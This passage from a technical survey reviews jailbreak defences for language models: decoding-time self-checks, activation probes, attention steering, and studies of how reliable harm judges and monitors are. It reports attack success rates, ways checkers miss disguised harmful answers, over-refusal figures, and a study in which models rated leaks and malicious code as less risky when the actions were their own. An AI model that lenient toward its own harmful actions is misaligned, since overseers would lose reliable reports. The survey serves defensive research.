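In *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (AED), Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term "self-evaluation" for a process in which the model predicts the next token twice, without being asked about harm. The first prediction uses the user's request and the answer so far, as in normal decoding. The second uses only the answer so far, placed after "Assistant:". The second prediction can't follow a jailbreak directly, because the request is missing. It resembles a checker that reads only the answer, but it produces scores for possible next tokens instead of a verdict.

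The software blends the two sets of scores:

blended scores = (1 − w) × scores with the request + w × scores without it

The weight w depends on how undecided the model is. A jailbreak often leaves both compliance and refusal fairly probable, so more tokens than usual are serious candidates for the next position. The software counts the candidates needed to reach a fixed total probability and compares the count with S, the largest count on a sample of harmless requests. If K₁ is the count with the request and K₂ the count without it, the formula for the weight simplifies to

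w = 1 / (1 + e^−(K₁ − K₂ − S·B))

where B is a constant that the developer chooses. Say that S is 10 and B is 1 (invented numbers). A jailbreak that gives counts of 40 and 12 makes the exponent −18, and w is almost exactly 1. A harmless request with counts of 2 and 3 makes it +11, and w is almost 0. In practice the formula works nearly as a switch between the two predictions.

The software does this only for the first 30 tokens, which determined whether models of this period refused. As a result, generation took 1.04 times as long as usual on Llama 2 and Vicuna, compared with 1.18 and 1.46 times for LLM Self Defense in the same experiment. False refusals were also rarer. Llama 3 8B refused 33.3% of ordinary instructions with the yes-or-no check but 2.0% with AED, which is the same rate as with no defence.

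The published results are refusal rates. Subtracting them from 100% gives the attack success rates below, without the defence and then with it.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | ICA | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5% → 7.5% | 56.5% → 20.5% | 0% → 0% | 46.0% → 9.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 40.0% → 6.4% | 54.5% → 23.7% | 100% → 5.0% | 56.4% → 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.7% → 15.0% | 26.0% → 10.0% | 4.0% → 0% | 6.0% → 5.6% |
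| Gemma 1.1 7B | 38.0% → 20.0% | 78.0% → 66.0% | 8.0% → 2.0% | 8.0% → 6.0% |
| Guanaco 7B | 34.0% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 24.0% | 0% → 0% | 11.0% → 11.0% |

Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a long list. Some of these phrases, such as "As a", "illegal" and "How not to", can also appear in harmful answers, so the true attack success rates are probably higher. The comparison also comes from AED's own developers, and the main results for RAIN and Progressive Self-Reflection likewise come from the developers of those methods. Wang and colleagues' September 2026 comparison of 16 defences includes neither RAIN nor AED.

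AED's weakest result, against AutoDAN on Gemma, is consistent with how the method works. AutoDAN pushed the number of candidates to more than twice its usual limit in 83% of cases on Vicuna, but in only 1% on Gemma. Gemma complied with little sign of uncertainty, so there was little to trigger AED's switch to the other prediction.

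## Using signals inside the model

A checker's written verdict of "harmless" looks the same whether the model gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%. Software that can read the probabilities gets a graded score and can set its own threshold. It can also read the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token on the way to a prediction. RAIN relied on a written choice between two options, and Progressive Self-Reflection moved partway toward using internal signals by comparing the probabilities of two words. The methods below don't ask the model a question about harm.

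### The probability of a warning (SafeProbing)

SafeProbing, which Zhao and colleagues published in January 2026, builds on the warnings that jailbroken models sometimes add to harmful answers. The software tests how ready the model is to write such a warning while the answer is still in progress. At a checkpoint, it takes the request and the answer so far, appends the words "Note that this is", and measures how probable the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical":

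L = −(1/m) Σ log P(dᵢ | request, answer so far, "Note that this is", d₁…dᵢ₋₁)

Here d₁ to dₘ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical", and L is the average loss, which is low when the model gives the phrase a high probability. If L is below 2.0, a typical probability of at least 14% per token, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise the generator continues as if nothing had been added. The software places checkpoints at random on 20% of the tokens.

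The result depends heavily on when the check runs. In one published example, a model answers a disguised request about identity theft. The loss on the phrase is 4.37 after the introduction, between 0.07 and 0.23 in the harmful part, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting oneself. These losses correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 1%, 79% to 93%, and 0.5%, so a check at the end would have passed this answer.

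The next table shows how often three attacks succeeded with different numbers of checkpoints. DRA disguises the request, as ReNeLLM does. AutoDAN-Turbo automatically searches for jailbreak strategies.

| Model and attack | No defence | One check at the end | Checks on 5% of tokens | Checks on 20% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 73.3% | 71.2% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReNeLLM | 79.6% | 66.9% | 18.5% | 12.1% |
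| Qwen2.5 7B, DRA | 94.4% | 38.5% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 84.8% | 13.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ReNeLLM | 99.2% | 24.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B, DRA | 84.4% | 9.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

On Qwen, a single check at the end did little to stop AutoDAN-Turbo. The yes-or-no question from LLM Self Defense, also asked after the answer is complete, let through only 12.3% of the same attacks. The problem therefore seems to be the phrase rather than its timing, since "this" most naturally refers to whatever the model wrote last.

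These results come from the full version of SafeProbing, which involves some fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples, most of them answers labelled harmful or harmless, so that it would assign the warning a higher probability after harmful text and a lower one after harmless text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The original model is unchanged and generates the whole answer, while the tuned copy only computes the loss at the checkpoints. The full version therefore isn't a self-check, because the checker and the generator have different weights.

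They also tested the method without any tuning, and that version is a self-check. The table gives average attack success over the same three attacks and the over-refusal rate on XSTest's safe requests.

| Version | Threshold | Qwen: attack success / over-refusal | Mistral: attack success / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 82.4% / not reported | 89.5% / not reported |
| Untuned | 1.0 | 24.9% / 4.0% | 30.5% / 0.8% |
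| Untuned | 1.5 | 15.3% / 6.0% | 19.6% / 1.6% |
| Untuned | 2.0 | 9.7% / 9.2% | 12.6% / 6.8% |
| Untuned | 2.5 | 6.9% / 15.2% | 6.9% / 20.4% |
| Tuned | 2.0 | 6.9% / 7.2% | 2.2% / 4.4% |
| Backtranslation | – | 22.9% / 14.8% | 31.9% / 22.8% |

At a threshold of 2.0, the untuned version beat backtranslation on both measures. Tuning mostly reduced refusals of safe requests at a given level of protection. On Qwen, the tuned checker stopped as many attacks as the untuned one did at a threshold of 2.5, but refused half as many safe requests. The untuned version did less well on some other models, with DRA still succeeding 52% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 50% on Qwen3 8B and 45% on GLM-4 9B. Tuning reduced these rates to 25%, 31% and 39%.

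A threshold applies only to the phrase it was set for. When AutoDAN got harmful answers from the untuned Qwen, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 2.28 for "against the law", which was too high to trigger a refusal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first phrase detects harm best, but their comparison covers only harmful answers, and a phrase the model found likely after any text would score just as well. The phrase also defines what counts as harm, so it may be a poor fit for advice that is dangerous but legal.

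With checks on 20% of tokens, an answer took 1.48 times as long as usual, compared with 1.30 times for the yes-or-no check and 2.19 times for backtranslation. Checking only 5% of tokens reduced the 1.48 to 1.12, with only slightly weaker protection. Scores for answer quality and mathematics barely changed. The checker reads the request as well as the answer, so it is exposed to any jailbreak in the request. These tests used only static attacks. A later section covers SafeProbing's results in a comparison from September 2026.

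### Steering with the model's own examples (AlignEZ)

Software that runs a model can change its activations as well as read them. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving that point in a particular direction can change a property of the text, such as its politeness. Most steering methods find the direction by comparing texts that people have labelled. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, had the model write the texts itself. Their method, AlignEZ, works as follows:

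1. For each request in a set, the model describes the traits of a helpful agent and of a harmful one.
2. The model answers the request twice, once with each description in the prompt. The software discards pairs of answers that are too similar.
3. The software records the activations at the last token of each answer and subtracts those of the harmful answer from those of the helpful one.
4. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions along which these differences vary.
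5. When a new request arrives, the software picks the five layers where the request's activations line up most strongly with the directions, and edits the activations there as the model writes.

To reduce harm, the edit removes whatever part of the activations x points along a direction θ:

x ← x − max(0, x·θ) θ

If x is (3, 1) and θ is (1, 0), the product x·θ is 3 and x becomes (0, 1). If x is (−3, 1), the product is negative and x stays the same. A second formula adds helpfulness by moving x along the direction by at most one unit.

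The method uses the model's judgment only in the first two steps, when the model shows what it takes harmful and helpful answers to be. The method does not assess the answer that the user is about to receive. Singular value decomposition also finds a line but does not determine which end of it is harmful. The software treats a direction as harmful if it points the same way as the request's activations, but the sign in the decomposition is arbitrary, and reversing it would change that result. The steps above do not specify how to choose the sign.

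The tests used base models, which have no safety training. GPT-4 compared each edited answer with the unedited one, and the net gain is the share of edited answers judged better minus the share judged worse. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The other tasks were writing, common-sense reasoning, and mathematics and coding.

| Model | Better on harmful requests | Worse on harmful requests | Net gain on harmful requests | Average net gain on other tasks |
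|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.6% | 25.8% | −2.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 11.1% | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 16.3% | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 9.6 |

The headline "up to 19.9%" comes from mathematics and coding on the 3B model. The gains on harmful requests were much smaller, and even the largest could be due to chance. The percentages for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with 25 better answers and 16 worse ones out of 98, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in five. ITI, a steering method that uses labelled data, averaged a net gain of 3.5 points on harmful requests, compared with 2.8 for AlignEZ. These figures are not attack success rates, because an answer can be better than another and still be harmful.

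The quality of the model's own examples may limit the method. A separate model trained to rate answers rated the "helpful" answer to a harmful request higher in 71.8% of the pairs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, but in only 55.8% of those from Llama 3.2 1B. Random choice would give 50%. The smallest model was also the one that AlignEZ made slightly worse.

*Can Language Models Safeguard Themselves, Instantly and For Free?*, a 2024 workshop abstract on an earlier version of the work, makes a stronger claim about safety. It reports that AlignEZ narrowed the gap between base models and safety-tuned ones by 17% on average. The later results on harmful requests give little reason to use AlignEZ as a defence against jailbreaks.

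### Steering by the spread of attention (TERM)

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, steer a frozen model without any direction for harm or helpfulness. They use attention, the mechanism by which each layer draws on earlier tokens. For every token, the layer gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. Entropy measures how widely the weights are spread:

H = −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

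where n is the number of tokens considered and pᵢ is the weight on token i. With four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12.

Some harmless prompts naturally produce widely spread attention, so the software compares each answer with its own prompt. It averages the entropy over the last part of the prompt, then over the most recent tokens as the answer grows, and takes the difference minus a small margin. It divides this by the usual size of recent differences and converts the result into a number η between 0 and 1. A running total C then accumulates these numbers:

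Cₜ = ρCₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)ηₜ

The constant ρ determines how slowly old values fade. The total controls the intervention at one layer. A layer works by adding an update to the activations it receives, and TERM multiplies that update, for recent tokens only, by

ω = 1 − βC, with a minimum of −1

where β sets the strength. With invented values of ρ = 0.9, β = 2 and a steady η of 0.8, the effect builds up like this:

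| Token of the answer | C | ω | Effect on the layer's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.84 | slightly weaker |
| 10 | 0.52 | −0.04 | almost cancelled |
| 30 | 0.77 | −0.53 | reversed at half strength |

A single token with unusually spread attention therefore has little effect, but a long run of them can reverse what the layer does.

The main test covered seven attacks and two sets of safe requests on sensitive subjects. AdaSteer, another steering method, was the strongest of the seven rival defences.

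| Model | Attack success: no defence / AdaSteer / TERM | Over-refusal: no defence / AdaSteer / TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% / 8.1% / 3.0% | 5.6% / 2.1% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% / 8.3% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 8.9% / 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.7% / 14.1% / 10.7% | 13.7% / 7.2% / 6.8% |

These are excellent results, and defences don't usually make a model refuse fewer safe requests than it did before. TERM also kept 94.3% of the normal generation speed on Llama. But it was less effective on all nine other models that Dang and colleagues tried, so a developer can't assume that the figures for the three main models will carry over. Attack success fell from 55.4% to 13.0% on Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 33.3% to 31.6% on Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 14B, it fell from 27.3% to 20.9%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

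The researchers also tested the method on Llama with one part removed at a time. Without the comparison with the prompt, the model refused 77.8% of safe requests, and without the running total it refused 83.4%. When they prevented ω from going below zero, attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time, nearly as often as with no defence. The protection therefore depends on reversing the layer's update, not just weakening it.

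TERM counts as steering rather than self-judgment because the model never assesses whether its text is harmful. Dang and colleagues describe their signal as a control input, "not a label of harmfulness". TERM also falls outside inference-time self-alignment as defined here, which requires the model's own judgment to guide the output. The paper doesn't establish why widely spread attention should accompany a jailbreak. In the test used to choose layers, entropy at the best layers separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, which is some evidence of a link. But the harmless requests were school maths problems, which differ from harmful requests in much more than harm. Because of this test, setting up TERM requires labelled prompts, even though the method has no predefined target. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

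### Trained probes in a commercial system (Constitutional Classifiers)

A developer with enough labelled examples can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise harm in a language model's activations. The model's weights stay fixed, but the probe learns what counts as harmful from the examples, so its output isn't the model's own judgement.

In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for small language models. It reads the activations at the last token of the request and can block it before the model writes anything. Jailbreaks were generally easier to distinguish from harmless requests than plain harmful requests were. This suggests that the probe partly detects the style of an attack, in which case it might miss attacks in a new style.

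Anthropic uses probes to protect its Claude models. The first version of the system, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had no probes. It used separate models to read the request and the answer, trained on synthetic text generated from written rules about what is allowed. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

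Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the current design. A linear probe monitors Claude as it writes. At each token it computes

probability of harm = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations from all layers, W and b are the trained weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe's score is high, the software sends the request and answer to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45. Everything that judges harm is therefore trained, and the system reuses only the activations that Claude computes anyway. This makes the probe extremely cheap. On Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma needs about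 8 billion to read one.

The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token. If an exchange starts innocently and turns harmful later, its innocent opening is also labeled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that low scores on such an opening added little penalty. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, because otherwise one odd token could flag a whole answer.

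To test the system, Anthropic invited people to find jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four designs, with computation measured relative to the first.

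| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

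The clearest improvement is the lower extra computation, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of what the main model uses. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on a single vulnerability. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at the first design's rate 3.7, so finding only one could be luck. No one in the test found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. No one testing the third design had either, but experts working outside the test later found such attacks with considerable effort and automated tools.

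Anthropic compares the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for the original system. The improvement over its later version of that system was smaller, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and two of the other designs refused slightly less. The 0.05% counts all refused traffic, including requests that deserved refusal, so it is not an over-refusal rate. It also comes from one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may not apply to later models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a reporter asked it "What is protein?" and the safety filters switched him to a less capable model.

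The first design was weak against attackers who got Claude to write harmful answers in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the request. Any checker that sees only the answer, including a self-check, would share this weakness. The probe and the outside classifier made fairly different mistakes, and together they did better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. This supports the earlier argument for using a checker with different weights, although the probe here reads the generator's own activations.

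Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than what it represents internally. The attacks in *HARC* that weakened a model's internal signal of harmfulness are some evidence against this.

A written verdict can also reuse the main model's work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-check that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. The software has already stored the activations for the conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few words. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94%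 of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, which also makes mistakes. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers in a system that refuses 0.05% of traffic, but it may be acceptable for deciding which conversations to examine further.

### Who can read the signals

These methods need different kinds of access to the model:

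| Method | What the software reads | What it changes | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeProbing, untuned | probability of a chosen phrase after a half-written answer | nothing | some, to set the threshold |
| SafeProbing, tuned | the same | weights of the checker's copy | about 1,000 |
| AlignEZ | activations | activations | none |
| TERM | attention weights and activations | activations | some, to choose the layer |
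| Probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ | activations | nothing | a large set of exchanges |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can use all of these methods. A developer who uses a closed model through an API usually gets only text, as PARDEN did from Claude. Even an API that shows the probabilities of the words the model chose may not give the probability of a phrase the developer supplies, or let the developer interrupt an answer every few tokens. AlignEZ and TERM alter the computation while it runs, which only the company that operates a closed model can do.

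A developer who can see only the model's text can still get a rough graded score by asking for a verdict many times and counting the answers. With 20 verdicts, the standard error is about 11 percentage points when the model is equally likely to give either answer, and each verdict requires another paid call. The company running the model can get a far more precise score from a single pass. But it must retrain its probes whenever it changes the model's weights, because the activations change too, while a written question can be reused unchanged.

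## How well models judge their own text

A self-check works only if the model recognises harm in text it has written itself. The evidence for this is mixed. The models tested with RAIN ranged from chance to 98% accuracy, depending on their size, and the yes-or-no question caught almost everything in 2023 but much less in later tests. Studies of automated judges add to this evidence, because a judge does almost the same job as a checker: it is a model that reads the answers after an experiment and decides which attacks succeeded. In 2026, several groups compared judges with human labels.

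### Recognising a harmful answer

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods on 60 harmful questions against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They removed the refusals, which are easy to judge, and labelled 330 other answers by hand. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it addressed the harmful question and answered it completely. Three annotators independently labelled 100 of the answers, and their agreement was 0.86 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

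The researchers then gave the 330 answers to judges from earlier papers and to their own. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were successful jailbreaks.

| Judge | Model that judges | Accuracy | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar prompt | GPT-4o mini | 29.1% | 23.6% | 98.6% |
| HarmBench prompt | GPT-4o mini | 79.7% | 52.7% | 80.8% |
| PastTense prompt | GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 39.9% | 75.3% |
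| CodeAttack prompt | GPT-4o mini | 75.2% | 46.1% | 72.6% |
| StrongREJECT prompt | GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| DAN prompt | GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 0% | 0% |
| HarmBench classifier | fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 84.9% |
| Refusal words, then a guard model | Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o mini | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% |

GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers, so seven of these rows are in effect self-checks. With the same weights in all seven, the true positive rate ranged from 0% to 98.6% depending on the prompts. The accuracy column doesn't show much of this variation. The percentages imply that 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would be 77.9% accurate, the same as the Llama Guard method.

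JailMeter splits an answer into passages, extracts those relevant to the question, and repeats the extraction until ratings of relevance and brevity stop improving. The model then checks whether the extract answers the question. This last step alone had a true positive rate of 75% and a precision of 71%. Much of the full procedure's gain therefore comes from removing the padding that jailbreaks add to an answer. The full procedure takes about ten calls and 54 seconds per answer.

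The 97% may not carry over to a defence, because JailMeter has the original harmful question in plain words, whereas a checker in a product has only the disguised request or no request at all. The results also depend heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5 7B, which is about the size of most models in the earlier tests, JailMeter caught only 5 of the 73 successful jailbreaks. A stronger model isn't always better. GPT-4o had a lower true positive rate than GPT-4o mini (86%) and lower precision (77%), and the StrongREJECT prompt caught nothing with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

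In other tests, judges mostly counted too many answers as successful. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had five graduate students label answers that four models gave under five attacks, and settled disagreements by majority vote. An answer counted as a success only if it was on topic, detailed and correct. By this standard, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 39% according to a widely used GPT-4 judge and 70% according to a search for refusal words. SelfDefend and AED reported results based on refusal words, so their attack success rates may be far too high by the stricter standard.

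Liu and colleagues attribute most of the excess to answers that drift off topic or are too vague to help anyone. Their method, FJAR, compares each answer with a reference that lists what a complete answer would contain, and its average was 10%. But they don't report precision or true positive rates, and a judge could also produce a good average if its misses and false alarms cancelled out.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found the opposite error, with judges missing harmful answers. It used 596 human-labelled answers from the validation set of the HarmBench classifier. Three general-purpose language models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, with precision between 81% and 94%. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% with a precision of 84%, though it may have had an advantage on its own validation set. A language model can therefore err in either direction, depending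 on the prompt, the answers and the definition of success. Misses are the more serious error for a defence. Some false alarms may not be errors at all, because a developer might still want to block a vague or half-finished answer to a harmful question, even though it fails as a jailbreak under the strict definitions.

The lowest accuracy comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). It tested four judges, all trained for the task, against 6,642 human labels, which counted even partial compliance as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But the labellers saw only answers that a fifth judge had flagged, and they labelled just 1,437 of these (22%) as harmful. This selection left out the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary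 mix of answers.

The judges also tended to misjudge the same answers. When all the others misjudged an answer, those three were right only 17% to 30% of the time. Using a different model as the checker, or taking a vote among several, may therefore catch fewer extra mistakes than a developer would expect.

### When the checker and the scorer share a weakness

Researchers often use a language model to score a defence that itself relies on a language model. If both models miss the same kind of harm, the defence releases the harmful answer and the scorer marks it as safe. As a made-up example, suppose a checker misses 20 of 100 harmful answers. A scorer that catches 90% of harmful answers, regardless of whether the checker caught them, would report 18 of those 20 as breaches. A scorer that misses much the same kinds of harm as the checker might overlook 15 and report only 5. Self-refinement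 is the extreme case, because the same cost model was both checker and scorer.

False alarms shared by the checker and the judge also make a defence look more effective than it is. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the attack success rate was 39% according to the GPT-4 judge and 11% according to humans. A checker that blocked only the off-topic and unhelpful answers the judge had wrongly counted as successes could appear to cut the rate from 39% to 11% without stopping any real jailbreaks.

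False alarms matter more when an attack makes many attempts, because studies usually count the attack as successful if any one attempt succeeds. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 1,000 and the attack will be wrongly counted as a success. Some of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

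A researcher who has human labels for a sample can correct the reported rate:

true rate = reported rate × precision / true positive rate

The HarmBench prompt in the table flagged 34% of the answers. Multiplying by its precision of 52.7% removes the false alarms and gives 17.9%. Dividing that by its true positive rate of 80.8% adds back the harmful answers it missed and gives 22.1%, the correct share. Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao recommend multiplying by precision, but that alone leaves out the misses. Precision also falls as harmful answers become rarer, so a researcher has to measure it again with the defence switched on.

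### Leniency toward a model's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs above others that human annotators consider equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries of news articles, self-preference rose in proportion to self-recognition. On one set of articles, the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed when the researchers swapped the labels showing which model had written each summary.

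Models may favor answers from their own family simply because that text is more predictable to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges assigned a typical probability of about 50% per token to answers from their own family, compared with 25% for other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%.

A preference for a familiar style can easily settle a choice between two good summaries, but it doesn't necessarily make a checker miss harm, because the checker judges whether a single answer is harmful. However, the bias isn't limited to cases where either choice would be reasonable. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that self-recognition and self-preference are also correlated, at 0.63, when the judge's own answer is wrong.

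To test for self-preference in safety judgments, researchers first have to separate it from general leniency. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, does this by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall average + judge's leniency + answering model's quality + remainder

Three judges scored 25 models. If a judge favoured its own family, its scores for that family would show a large positive remainder. Llama 4 Maverick's scores were lenient by 0.075 overall, but its remainder for its own family was −0.009. The largest own-family remainder was 0.012, for Claude Opus 4.8, while remainders for other pairs reached 0.058. This is good evidence that at least these three judges did not favour their own families.

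Results from other studies vary. *CAREBench* (2026) used a similar correction on 7,489 verdicts about child safety and found that judges were modestly less likely to fail answers from their own model family. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, a Gemini judge gave its own family's answers an average score of 4.14, while Claude and GPT-5 gave the same answers 3.16. But Gemini also flagged far fewer failures overall. For example, it flagged 9.7% of replies to people in crisis, while Claude flagged 30.8%. Much of Gemini's apparent self-preference may therefore be general leniency.

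*MHSafeEval* (2026) reports no self-preference in labels of harmful counselling, because GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini judge agreed about as often on OpenAI models' text as on Gemini's. This is weak evidence, since agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient. More worryingly, the two judges' agreement was close to chance for five of the eight models. *ADVERSA* (2026) compared how models judged their own answers to attacks with how they judged other models' answers, but it had only 15 conversations and left the question of self-preference open.

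On this evidence, models show little or no favouritism toward their own family in most safety judgments. General leniency seems to be the larger problem for a self-check, and using a checker from another family would not help if that checker were also lenient.

### The effect of asking in the same conversation

Where a text appears can affect a model's rating of it more than who wrote it does. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same material in three formats. In one, the material appeared in the user's message in a fresh context. In the other two, it was part of the model's own turn, and the model rated it either in that turn or in its next one. The material included code, emails that leaked confidential documents, and other risky actions.

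Models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction when that code appeared in their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

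Stating who wrote the code had little effect on the rating, usually less than half a point out of ten. The label swap by Panickssery and colleagues gave a different result, perhaps because their models were choosing between two texts instead of rating one. Telling a model that another model wrote the answer may therefore do little. Judging the answer in a fresh context, as LLM Self Defense and PARDEN do, is more effective. RAIN, Progressive Self-Reflection and SafeProbing judge the answer in the context where it was generated, so they may be more exposed to this bias.

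The bias was strongest when a model rated text it had actually written, so tests that use other models' text can miss it. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 rate whether its own code was correct, the AUC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same formats, the AUC stayed at 0.99, though part of that difference could be due to using a different rater. The study had no comparable measure of correctness for the harm ratings, so it shows that those ratings shift but not how many more harmful answers a checker would miss.

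### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The experiments studied the model that answers, but a checker, like that model, has to apply a rule to text that an attacker may have shaped.

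More reasoning helped most when the rule was clear. In some tasks, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring instructions planted in the text, and in others they had to answer a question from a web page that contained misleading instructions. In most settings, the attack success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased. More reasoning also helped the models resist 35 known jailbreaks, tested on 60 harmful requests.

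Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that more reasoning helped when the requests were harmful and an attacking model revised its attempts. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They attribute this mainly to ambiguity, because many of the answers counted as successes contained general information that their policy arguably allowed. Rewording the harmful requests raised another attack's success rate from under 5% to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning did not lower it. They again found that it was often unclear whether the answers broke the rules.

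Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 working attacks at each reasoning level, and the researchers tried each attack at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

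More reasoning made the model harder to attack, but about a fifth of the borrowed attacks still worked at the top three reasoning levels. The researchers compare the model to a judge applying a law someone else wrote. Reasoning can help the judge apply the law better, but it can't fix a vague law. A self-check that asks only whether a text is "harmful" is very vague, so the model may need a written policy before extra reasoning helps much.

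Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that longer reasoning also makes smaller open reasoning models more robust, but makes them less robust if the attacker can read it. A developer should therefore hide a checker's reasoning from users. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation increases robustness more in models that are already robust. If the same holds for judging harm, the weakest checkers would gain the least.

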